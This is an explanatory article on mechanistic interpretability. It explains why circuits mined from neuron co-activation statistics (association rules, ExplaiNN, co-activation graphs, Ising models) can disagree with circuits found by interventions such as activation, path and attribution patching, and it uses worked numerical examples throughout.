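# Why co-activation statistics and intervention-based circuits can disagree

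## What does each method measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers have two main ways to find which internal parts produce a given behaviour. They can run the network on many inputs, record its internal values and look for parts that become active together, or they can change an internal value and observe what happens later in the network. The two methods often produce different maps of the network. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) centres its analysis on the distinction behind this disagreement, which is that only some of the information visible in a network's internal values has a causal role in what the network does.

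### Units and the residual stream

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and passes on the results. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers design this algorithm, but they do not specify what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

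A unit is any internal part whose value a researcher records or changes. The smallest common unit is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In the classic design, that function turns every negative sum into zero. A unit's value on a given input is its activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. Language models split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each neuron computes a separate activation at every token position, so a 500-token text yields 500 activations per neuron. Anyone who reports that two units fire together therefore has to say whether they fire at the same token position or merely in the same text.

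Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, a list of numbers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The stream begins as a vector that stands for the token itself, the embedding. Every layer then adds to it twice, first through its attention heads and then through a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If one leaves out a rescaling step that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights, the whole history of the stream is a sum:

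residual stream after layer L = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads up to L + outputs of all MLP blocks up to L

An attention head takes information from the stream at one token, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at another. Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual textbook description of a layer's heads as a single joint operation is algebraically the same as running each head separately and adding up the results. An MLP neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by its current activation and adds the product to the stream at the same position. Researchers describe layers as "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) explains that because layers share the stream, a signal that a head or neuron adds at one layer travels on to all later layers, where other components can read, transform or amplify it. The signal stays in the stream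 unless a later component cancels it.

Almost any unit can influence almost any unit downstream of it, including units many layers away. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are possible flows of information, and defines a circuit as the sparse part of that graph responsible for a given behaviour. Only a small fraction of the possible edges matter. A single attention head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap and never interact.

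In a toy model, Elhage and colleagues found a small circuit whose two heads act at different tokens. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a sentence about Mr Dursley, whose name the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When a second "Mr D" appears later, the model should continue with "urs". One head has already written into the residual stream at the first "urs" that the previous token was "D". A second head, in a later layer, reads this information at the new "D" and raises the probability of "urs". A tally that paired activations only at the same position would therefore never pair the first head's contribution with the second head's response.

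Neurons are awkward units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated concepts. To get around this, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, together with its activation, is called an SAE latent. Latents are often easier to name than neurons, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory or have no causal role.

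*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features (the meaningful variables that SAE latents are supposed to capture) as hypotheses about what the model uses. A neuron is part of the network itself, but a latent's activation depends on both the network and the autoencoder trained to read it, and a different autoencoder might divide the same layer differently.

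### Observing A and setting A

Suppose a network has two units, A and B. Co-activation statistics describe how B usually behaves on inputs where A is active. This observational quantity is written P(B | A = a), the distribution of B's activation given that A's activation happens to be a. Interventions measure how B would behave if A were set to a and the input stayed the same. This interventional quantity is written P(B | do(A = a)). Interventions can also measure the effect of A on the network's output instead of on B.

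The probabilities here come from variation in the inputs, since a network computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. A researcher draws texts from some collection, and P(B | A = a) describes B across the texts on which A takes the value a without intervention. For P(B | do(A = a)), she sets A to a on every text in the collection and measures B across all of them.

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains P(Y = y | do(X = x)) as the frequency with which Y = y would occur if someone enforced X = x uniformly over the whole population. People often picture this intervention as surgery on a diagram of causes and effects. *Causality, mediation and time* describes it as removing the arrows that point into X and leaving the rest of the system alone. In a network, the program computes everything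 up to A in the ordinary way, overwrites A's activation with the chosen number, and then computes everything after A, so whatever normally determines A does not affect its value in that run.

The two expressions differ when A and B share a cause. Suppose that 10 texts out of 100 contain the word "Paris", and that A and B both respond to the word but have no connection with each other. B always fires on the texts where A fires, so the observed probability is 1. If we force A to fire on all 100 texts, B still fires only on the 10 that contain the word, so the probability under intervention is 0.1, the same as B's rate without intervention. The word is a confounder, an outside factor that drives both variables.

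In cancer genetics, *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* warns against predicting the effect of blocking a mutation in gene C by looking only at tumours in which C has not mutated, because those tumours may differ from the rest in other ways. A doctor who wants to prevent the mutation needs to know what tumours would look like if C could not mutate. Whenever the mutation shares causes with other events, that distribution differs from the one observed in tumours where C happens not to have mutated.

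Interventions also capture the direction of influence between units, which co-activation statistics cannot because they are symmetric. If A fires with B more often than their separate rates would predict, the excess is the same whichever unit one starts from. With an intervention, changing a unit in layer 3 may alter one in layer 10, but changing the unit in layer 10 leaves layer 3 unchanged in that run.

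### Association, influence and relevance to the output

Much of the confusion about circuits comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

Two units, A and B, are associated if P(B | A = a), the distribution of B's activation when A's activation is a, differs from B's overall distribution for some value of a. We can determine this for a given set of inputs from recorded activations, without intervening on the model.

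To claim that A influences B is to claim that changing A would change B. A record of co-firing cannot establish this, however long it is, because the same counts can arise when A influences B, when B influences A, or when the two share a cause. An intervention can test the claim by changing A and measuring B. It helps to compare B before and after the change on the same input, since averages can mislead. If raising A raises B on half the texts and lowers it on the other half, the average may hardly move even though A affects B every time. The effect may also be indirect. Changing a unit normally affects everything downstream, so B may respond only because some unit in between did. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a variant called path patching, which confines the change to one target and so tests for a direct connection.

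To test whether A matters to the output, we intervene on A and measure the output. We can't infer that A matters from the fact that A and B are active together, or that A drives B. A may strongly drive B even though nothing B adds to the residual stream affects the behaviour being studied. Conversely, if intervening on A severely degrades the output, that doesn't show whether B was involved.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If the activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode something else that shapes both these activations and the refusal. If she overwrites the activations and refusals become more or less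 frequent, she can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She still can't claim that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for attacks she hasn't tried.

An attention pattern can be associated with a behaviour that it suppresses. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined models on a bracket-matching task, in which some attention heads showed a hierarchical pattern that was associated with the models' following a rule about nested brackets. When the researchers intervened on the attention, they found that the pattern did not causally support the rule and sometimes suppressed it, since preventing the pattern could make the behaviour stronger. The pattern was still useful for predicting what the models would do on unfamiliar data. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the behaviour,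 but not for someone who plans to change it by editing those heads.

Both kinds of evidence are limited to the inputs used to collect them. Two units that fire together across news articles may be unrelated in computer code. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result of a patching intervention is likewise evidence only about the prompts tested.

### Why a network is an unusual case

In most sciences, it is hard to infer cause from association. Pearl argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, and that nothing in the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases reveals whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. An experiment can test this, but an epidemiologist often cannot run one, and can never repeat it on the same patient in the same state.

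A researcher with full access to a network can record every activation on every input. She can also set the activations of a whole layer, a single head, a neuron or an SAE latent, and she can rerun the same text as often as she likes with one number changed and everything upstream identical. Joshi and colleagues remain wary of claims about what a model would have done under an intervention that nobody ran. They add that overwriting an activation can change how the rest of the network processes it, so part of a measured effect may come from the procedure. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) likewise treats a single type of intervention as weak evidence, because each type requires choices about what to corrupt and what to put in its place. These problems affect the quality of the experiment, but the researcher can still run it.

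A researcher can also read the model's weights. Suppose neuron A is in an early layer and neuron B is in a later one, at the same token position. When A has activation a, it adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is A's fixed output vector. B multiplies each entry of the stream by the matching entry of its own input vector r and adds the results. A's direct contribution to B's sum is therefore a × (r · w). If r · w is zero, A has no direct effect on B, however often the two fire together. If it is large and positive, A's firing pushes B towards firing. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, because they act like a connection between layers that may be far apart. The calculation leaves out the rescaling step, any indirect route through units in between, and whether the push is big enough on a given text to make B fire. It is more complicated for attention heads, because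 a head has three sets of input weights and its effect depends on where it attends.

Sometimes the architecture alone rules out an influence that co-activation might suggest. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's output within that layer, so two that activate together on a text cannot cause each other's activation in that pass. In models that generate text from left to right, a later token cannot affect activations at an earlier one.

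Researchers can check a claim based on co-firing more thoroughly in a neural network than they usually can elsewhere. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A model with 50 layers, a residual stream of 1,000 entries and the typical 4,000 neurons in each MLP block has 200,000 neurons. One run on a text is enough to record all of them. Switching each neuron off in turn takes 200,000 runs on that same text, and switching off every possible pair takes about 20 billion. Recording activations takes so much less computation that researchers have a strong reason to start there and save interventions for a shortlist.

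## How are candidate circuits mined from co-firing patterns?

Several methods turn recorded activations into groups of units that fire together. Such a group is only a candidate circuit until interventions support it.

### Transactions, support, confidence and lift

Analysts first used association rule mining to find products that shoppers often bought together, calling each basket a transaction and each product in it an item. *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2015) applied the technique to an image-recognition network to find recurring parts of objects, such as cat faces. Mining candidate circuits follows the same steps.

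The researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activations. She picks a threshold and marks each unit as on or off for each input. Each input then becomes a transaction that lists the units that were on, and the strength of their activations drops out of the data. A program searches the transactions for sets of units that often appear together, and for rules of the form X → Y, meaning that when the units in X fire, the units in Y tend to fire too. Three numbers describe a rule:

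- support(X) = the share of transactions that contain every unit in X
- confidence(X → Y) = support(X and Y together) / support(X)
- lift(X → Y) = support(X and Y together) / (support(X) × support(Y))

The support of a rule "if X fires, Y fires" is usually how often X and Y fire together. Confidence is how often Y fires when X does. Lift is the observed rate of joint firing divided by the rate expected if X and Y were independent, so a lift of 1 means no association.

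Suppose units A and B each fire on 110 of 1,000 inputs, and both fire on 100. The rule A → B has a support of 0.10 and a confidence of 100/110, or 0.91. If the units were independent, they would fire together on about 12 inputs (1,000 × 0.11 × 0.11), so the lift is 100/12.1, or 8.3. The ordinary correlation between their on/off records is (0.10 − 0.0121) / (0.11 × 0.89) = 0.90.

Swapping A and B can change a rule's confidence, but not its lift or correlation. If B fired on 400 inputs instead of 110, and still on 100 of A's, the rule A → B would keep its confidence of 0.91, while B → A would have a confidence of only 0.25. The more confident rule always points from the rarer unit to the more common one, whichever comes first in the network. The arrow shows only which unit's firings are the denominator, so it isn't evidence about which unit influences the other.

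Confidence is also misleading when Y is very common. In a toy example from Li and colleagues, one item appears in all five transactions, so every rule that ends in that item has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 1.

The computation needed to search for sets grows quickly with their size. The layer that Li and colleagues mined has 4,096 units, which form about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. They used a standard algorithm called Apriori, which relies on the fact that a set can't be more frequent than any of its subsets. If A and B together fall below the minimum support, the algorithm skips every larger set that contains both.

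The output can still be enormous. If 20 units all fire together on a tenth of the inputs, every subset of them has a support of at least 0.10, and there are more than a million subsets. Data miners call this pattern explosion.

### ExplaiNN

Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, dealt with pattern explosion by scoring a whole set of rules at once. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, searches for rules between sets of neurons in different layers and favors the rule set that best compresses the activation data. It follows the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest lossless description of the model and the data together. A rule that repeats what another rule covers makes the model's description longer without shortening the data's, so ExplaiNN leaves it out.

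The paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, gives a small example with 100 transactions and four items, P, Q, R and S, which occur in 40, 35, 33 and 35 of them. Without any rules, a sender transmitting the data has to specify which transactions contain each item. There are about 2^93.5 ways to choose 40 transactions out of 100, so P takes 93.5 bits. Q and S take 89.8 bits each, and R takes 87.9. The counts take another 14.9 bits, for a total of 375.9.

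In this database, 30 of the 40 transactions with P also contain both Q and R. A sender who uses the rule P → QR needs as many bits as before for P and S. For Q and R, she specifies the 30 transactions out of P's 40 in which the rule holds (29.7 bits), then the 5 remaining occurrences of Q (26.2 bits) and the 3 remaining occurrences of R (17.3 bits). Q and R together now take 73.1 bits instead of 177.8. Stating the rule takes about 13 bits, and the total falls to 284.4 bits, so the rule is added to the set.

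Compression doesn't give the arrow a causal meaning either. In the earlier example, A and B each fire on 110 inputs, so A → B and B → A shorten the description by the same amount.

Real activations are noisy, and a strict rule fails if even one neuron is inactive. ExplaiNN therefore lets a rule apply when only some of the neurons in X are active, and hold when only some of those in Y are. Listing the exceptions takes extra bits, and the algorithm chooses the tolerance that gives the shortest total encoding. At the loosest setting, one active neuron in X is enough. Rules that start from class labels need this setting because each image has only one label.

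The algorithm builds rules greedily because it can't try every rule set. By the supplement's formula, two layers of three neurons each allow up to about 2^576 of them. For each neuron in the Y layer, ExplaiNN lists the X-layer units whose confidence exceeds a threshold and forms the best single rule from them. It then merges rules with similar X sets as long as merging shortens the description. Fischer and colleagues describe the confidence threshold and the limit on how much merged rules may differ as ways to save time, and say that the widest search compresses best. Tightening these settings may therefore produce different rules.

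The first test of ExplaiNN used artificial data, with between 10 and 500 rules planted in 10,000 transactions. The algorithm recovered them with high precision and recall, even when there was almost as much random noise as signal. ExplaiNN was then run on VGG-S, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The search took up to six hours on ordinary hardware, and runs across all the networks tested produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules. One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. An image generated to excite all five neurons showed the breeds' characteristic face, while images generated for the neurons one at a time showed little that a person could recognise. For Great Danes the algorithm found three separate rules, which matched dogs with different coats.

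ExplaiNN starts at the output and works backwards. The first rules have class labels on the left and neurons from the last hidden layer on the right. Those neurons then form the left side of rules about the previous layer, and so on back to a convolutional layer, where neurons respond to small regions of the image. Fischer and colleagues interpret the resulting chains as traces of how information flows through the network. Each link in a chain is a pattern of co-firing, and its arrow points from a later layer to an earlier one, opposite to the direction of computation.

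They ran one test that altered the network. For each class, they zeroed the weights to the class output from the last-layer neurons that the rules associated with that class. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen weights to the same output. Zeroing the mined neurons' weights reduced accuracy much more, in most cases to zero, and the network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as spotted salamander for fire salamander.

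This is good evidence that the mined neurons carry information the classifier needs, but a random subset is a weak baseline. The rules select neurons that fire on images of the class, whereas a random subset will include many that are silent on those images and so contribute nothing to the class score. A harder test would have compared the mined neurons with other neurons equally active on the class. The test also covered only the last step, from the final hidden layer to the output, not the longer chains.

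### Co-activation graphs

Another family of methods keeps every pair of units and analyses the whole network of correlations. In a co-activation graph, each node is a neuron, and each undirected edge is weighted by the correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of inputs. The correlations can use raw activations, so this approach doesn't need an on/off threshold.

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied this to a network that steers a simulated taxi. They ranked its neurons with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages:

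PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ W(i,j) × PR(j) / D(j)

The sum runs over the neighbours j of neuron i. W(i,j) is the weight of the edge between them, D(j) is the total weight of j's edges, N is the number of neurons and d is usually 0.85. The program starts all neurons with the same score and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. A neuron gets a high score if it correlates strongly with many other high-scoring neurons. This makes it central to the pattern of correlations, but not necessarily important to the output.

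They found groups with the Louvain algorithm, which divides the graph into communities to maximise modularity. Modularity is the share of edge weight inside communities, minus the share expected there if the edges were placed at random while each neuron kept its total edge weight. A value near zero means that the communities are no denser than expected by chance.

Gross and Spieker built two graphs of the same trained network, one using the 12 situations relevant to completing a single taxi job and the other using the 206 relevant to completing two. The communities of neurons overlapped by about 97% between the graphs, but the ranking of individual neurons changed with the inputs. The 50 top-ranked neurons differed, and the highest-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and the third for two.

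Some of the change in ranking may be noise. With 12 independent inputs, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated units will have a correlation stronger than ±0.58 by chance, compared with ±0.14 for 206 inputs. The correlations accurately describe the 12 situations, because these are all the relevant ones, but they are weak evidence about how the neurons are related in general.

As a check, the two researchers cut the connections leaving the highest-ranked input features. For the two-job task, these features were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. With the connections cut, the probability of finishing both jobs dropped from 1 to 0.25, as expected if the taxi picked one of its four destinations at random. They reported no comparison with low-ranked features, and cutting inputs doesn't test the ranking of the hidden neurons.

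Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, built a graph from only the neurons with the highest average activation for each class of image. Two of these neurons count as active together on an image when each exceeds its own average for that class. The weight of the edge between them is the share of the class's images on which this happens, summed over classes. Neurons that were often active for the same class tended to form a community, and modularity was closely related to training accuracy. The selection probably explains part of this grouping, since each class adds edges only between the neurons selected for it.

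Setting the threshold at a neuron's own average also changes what "active" means. Suppose a neuron's activation on one class stays between 4.9 and 5.1. With a threshold of zero, it is active for every image, so its firing gives no information about which other neurons fire. With a threshold at its own average, it is active for about half of the images, and small fluctuations determine which neurons it appears to fire with.

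### Pairwise Ising models

Rules and correlation graphs relate two units, or two sets of units, without controlling for the rest of the network, so a confounder can make them look related. A pairwise Ising model is meant to separate direct statistical links from those that other recorded units account for. Physicists developed the model for magnets. As *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009) explains, neuroscientists later fitted it to recordings of real neurons, after dividing time into short bins and marking each neuron as firing or silent in each bin.

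Write s_i = +1 if unit i is on and −1 if it is off. The model gives each on/off pattern s a probability proportional to

exp( Σ J(i,j) s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

The first sum runs over all pairs of units and the second over all single units. The field h_i reflects how often unit i fires overall. The coupling J(i,j) is positive if units i and j tend to share a state once the other units are taken into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The fields and couplings are chosen so that the model reproduces every unit's firing rate and every pairwise correlation. Of all the distributions that do this, the Ising model has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least structure beyond those rates and correlations.

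Fitting it directly would mean summing over every possible on/off pattern, and n units have 2^n of them. The usual shortcut, called pseudo-likelihood, uses the probability of one unit's state given all the others:

P(unit i is on | all other units) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(h_i + Σ J(i,j) s_j)))

This is a logistic regression of unit i on every other unit. The program fits these regressions for all units, with a penalty that favours couplings of zero. It also forces the couplings J(i,j) and J(j,i) to be equal, so a coupling, like lift and correlation, has no direction.

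The earlier counts show how conditioning works. With only A and B in the model, the coupling between them is a quarter of the natural logarithm of (100 × 880)/(10 × 10), a strong coupling of about 1.7. Suppose a third unit, C, fires on 121 of the 1,000 inputs, including every input on which A or B fires. Among those 121, B fires on 100 of the 110 inputs where A is on and on 10 of the 11 where A is off, which is 91% in both cases. Once we know that C is on, A's state tells us nothing more about B's. A model that includes C can therefore fit the data without a coupling between A and B, even though their correlation is still 0.90. If the researcher hasn't recorded C, the model will again have a strong coupling between A and B.

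In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fitted an Ising model to SAE latents. They studied concepts with a continuous or cyclical structure, such as temperature, colour or the days of the week, which a language model can represent along a curve or surface in its activations. An SAE tends to divide such a structure among many latents, each covering a small region. The researchers argue that raw co-activation is a poor guide to which latents belong to the same structure, because it doesn't distinguish latents that represent one concept from latents for separate concepts that often appear in the same text. Latents that fire on nearly everything also dominate raw co-activation. The Ising model gives these latents large fields and weak couplings.

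Their procedure marks a latent as on if its activation is above zero, fits the couplings, and runs Louvain on their absolute values. Finally, it checks the activations of each group for low-dimensional structure. Because the grouping ignores the sign of a coupling, latents that rarely fire together can end up in the same group. For example, a latent for Monday and one for Tuesday may almost never fire on the same token, and the strong negative coupling between them puts them in the same group. A search for frequent sets would miss that pair, since its support is close to zero.

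Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. When the SAE used an intermediate number of latents per input, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the shapes. The blocks were weaker when very few latents were active and fragmented when many were. The method was then applied to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing.

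It is less clear how much the conditioning adds. In a comparison of five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising model's couplings and conditional co-activation probability separated the three groups most cleanly. The correlation of activation strengths and the similarity of the latents' directions did not separate them. Conditional co-activation probability is essentially the confidence of a rule, so a much simpler statistic did about as well as the Ising model on this small test.

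SAEs can also violate a condition of the theory behind the couplings. A coupling of zero means that two units are independent given all the others, provided the model fits and every on/off pattern has some chance of occurring. TopK, a common type of SAE, allows at most k latents to be active on any input, so most patterns can't occur. When one latent is active, others are then less likely to be active because of the limit alone. The Llama experiment used a variant that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, which loosens the constraint on any single token. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of grouping after the fact a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the signal less clear.

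### How the researcher's choices change the map

All these methods depend on decisions that the researcher makes before any mining starts. The A and B counts show how far the numbers can move without any change to the network:

| Inputs and threshold | Support | Confidence | Lift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 inputs | 0.10 | 0.91 | 8.3 | 0.90 |
| 9,000 more inputs on which neither unit fires | 0.01 | 0.91 | 83 | 0.91 |
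| Only the 120 inputs on which at least one fires | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| Higher threshold: each unit on for 50 inputs, both for 30 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.58 |

Adding 9,000 inputs on which neither A nor B fires multiplies the lift by ten but doesn't change the confidence. Keeping only inputs on which at least one of them fires lowers the correlation from 0.90 to slightly below zero. A researcher can accidentally do something similar by recording activations only on prompts that trigger the behaviour she is studying, because the units involved may then be active almost all the time. Raising the threshold in this example increases lift but lowers confidence and correlation, so two researchers who rank pairs by different measures could disagree about whether the stricter threshold strengthened the link.

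Li and colleagues instead counted the K largest activations on each image patch as on, whatever their size. This keeps transactions short, but whether a unit counts as on then depends on how strongly other units fire. They tested transaction lengths of 10, 20 and 30 units on a standard image-classification benchmark and got average precision scores of 85.4%, 87.3% and 87.6%. Longer transactions kept more information, but the search grows exponentially with their length, so they chose 20.

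In a language model, the numbers also depend on whether a transaction is a token position or a whole text. The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues used for discovery has 32,768 latents. On average, 64 are active per token, so the average latent fires on one token in 512. If it fired at random, it would appear in about 62% of 500-token texts. With whole texts as transactions, no rule involving that latent could then have a lift above about 1.6, however closely its firing matched another latent's from token to token.

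With so many pairs, some will also have high lift by chance. Those 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs. If every latent fired independently on 20 of 10,000 tokens, an average pair would fire together on 0.04 tokens. Most pairs would never fire together, but about 21 million would do so at least once, and a single joint firing gives a lift of 25. That is three times the lift of A and B, which is based on 100 joint firings.

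Requiring at least five joint firings would leave, on average, fewer than one of these chance pairs among the 537 million. It would also remove every pair in which either latent fired fewer than five times, including pairs with latents for rare inputs that the researcher might care about.

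## How does patching identify a circuit, and when does it mislead?

Researchers mostly use activation patching to test a candidate circuit or to search for one. They copy a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measure how the output changes.

### One prompt pair, three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs. For example, a model should complete the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean prompt) and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted prompt) and records the output. In the third run, she uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one unit's activation with its value from the clean run, and lets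 everything after it compute as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that affects the answer.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The usual measure of a patch is the logit difference (LD), which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

recovered share = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

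Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one attention head raises it to 0.5. The patch has recovered 3.5 of the 7-point gap between the two runs, or half. Repeating the patched run for every head shows which heads matter for this pair of prompts.

A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that values can fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot or push the output the wrong way. Values in the middle can also mislead. A patch that left the model with no preference between the two cities would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 3/7, or 0.43, without making "Paris" any more likely than other cities. Looking at the two logits separately helps show whether "Paris" rose or "Rome" fell.

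Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss units that work against that answer. If the corrupted run already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001, no patch can lower it by more than 0.001, but the logit difference can keep falling.

### Denoising, noising and the natural indirect effect

Denoising restores a clean value in a corrupted run, while noising inserts a corrupted value into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two methods can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

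Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head breaks the behaviour, as does noising the neuron or the embedding of either word. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't help while "Peace" is missing, and restoring "Peace" doesn't help while the head has nothing useful to copy. Restoring the neuron is enough, because its clean activation already reflects both words. A high recovered share at a late unit therefore doesn't mean that earlier units are irrelevant. (When either of two units is enough by itself, it is noising that misses them.)

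Statisticians had a name for what noising measures before anyone patched a language model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the parts that pass through different intermediate variables. Write M(x) for a unit's activation on input x, and Y(x, m) for the output measure when the input is x and the unit is set to m. For a clean input x and a corrupted input x′:

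natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

The effect is indirect because it includes only the part of the total effect that passes through this unit. It is natural because the unit takes the value it would have on x′, not an arbitrary one. The total effect of changing the input is Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)), which in the example is −3 − 4 = −7.

If noising the head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2.5, the head's natural indirect effect is −1.5. Denoising the same head moved the logit difference by 3.5. Both measurements can be correct because the head's effect depends on the other units, which are processing the Eiffel Tower input in one experiment and the Colosseum input in the other. A paper that reports a head's "importance" therefore needs to specify the patching direction. Méloux and colleagues use noising, but point out that several common tools for finding circuits use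 denoising.

### Path patching

Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two structures that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, unit A influences unit C only through unit B. In the other, A influences C directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it.

Path patching separates them. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can change A's contribution to C's input and leave every other contribution alone:

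new input to C = stream in the clean run − A's clean output + A's corrupted output

She computes C's activation from this input, puts it into the clean run, and lets the rest of the network continue. B keeps its clean activation throughout. If A affects C only through B, C doesn't change. If both C and the output change, A has a direct connection to C that matters for the behaviour.

In the Nobel example, denoising the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the behaviour. To preserve the behaviour while noising everything else, the researcher has to keep both of those paths clean, along with the path from the head to the neuron. Noising therefore recovers the whole circuit, while denoising can restore the behaviour with only a cross-section of it.

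Testing connections takes far more runs than testing units. GPT-2 small, an early language model that many circuit studies use, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. These 156 components form about 12,000 pairs, most of which could be connections. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per connection for each prompt pair to get exact scores, so 500 prompt pairs would take up to 12 million runs.

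### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every unit. For denoising, the estimate is

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient in the corrupted run

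If a unit's output is a list of numbers, the researcher multiplies the output difference by the gradient entry by entry and adds up the products. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for a connection from A to C, using the difference in A's output and the gradient with respect to C's input. Both methods need two ordinary runs and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many units or connections the network has.

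The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a unit's activation a adds max(0, a − 2) to the logit difference, which is zero until a passes 2, and that a is 1 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run. Real patching would raise the logit difference by 2. But the slope at a = 1 is zero, so the estimate is (4 − 1) × 0 = 0 and the unit looks irrelevant. Networks have many flat stretches like this. A neuron that outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative doesn't respond to small changes in that range, and an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to small changes in its scores.

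A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean states. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the change from 1 to 4, and 1 for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by the total change of 3 gives the correct answer, 2. In a real network the correction is less exact because the method samples only a few points. The widely used method EAP-IG has more than one version, and one of them changes the model's input in small steps instead of the activation.

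### The replacement value

The simplest replacement for an activation is zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a unit's value is always between 8 and 10, zeroing it puts the network in a state it never enters on its own. The mean can be just as unnatural. A unit that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Copying the activation from another input avoids both problems, but the copied value may not fit with the activations around it.

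Patching can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two neurons whose joint activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each neuron's value is normal on its own. They proved that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce such combinations for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured departures from the natural distribution in language models under three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them.

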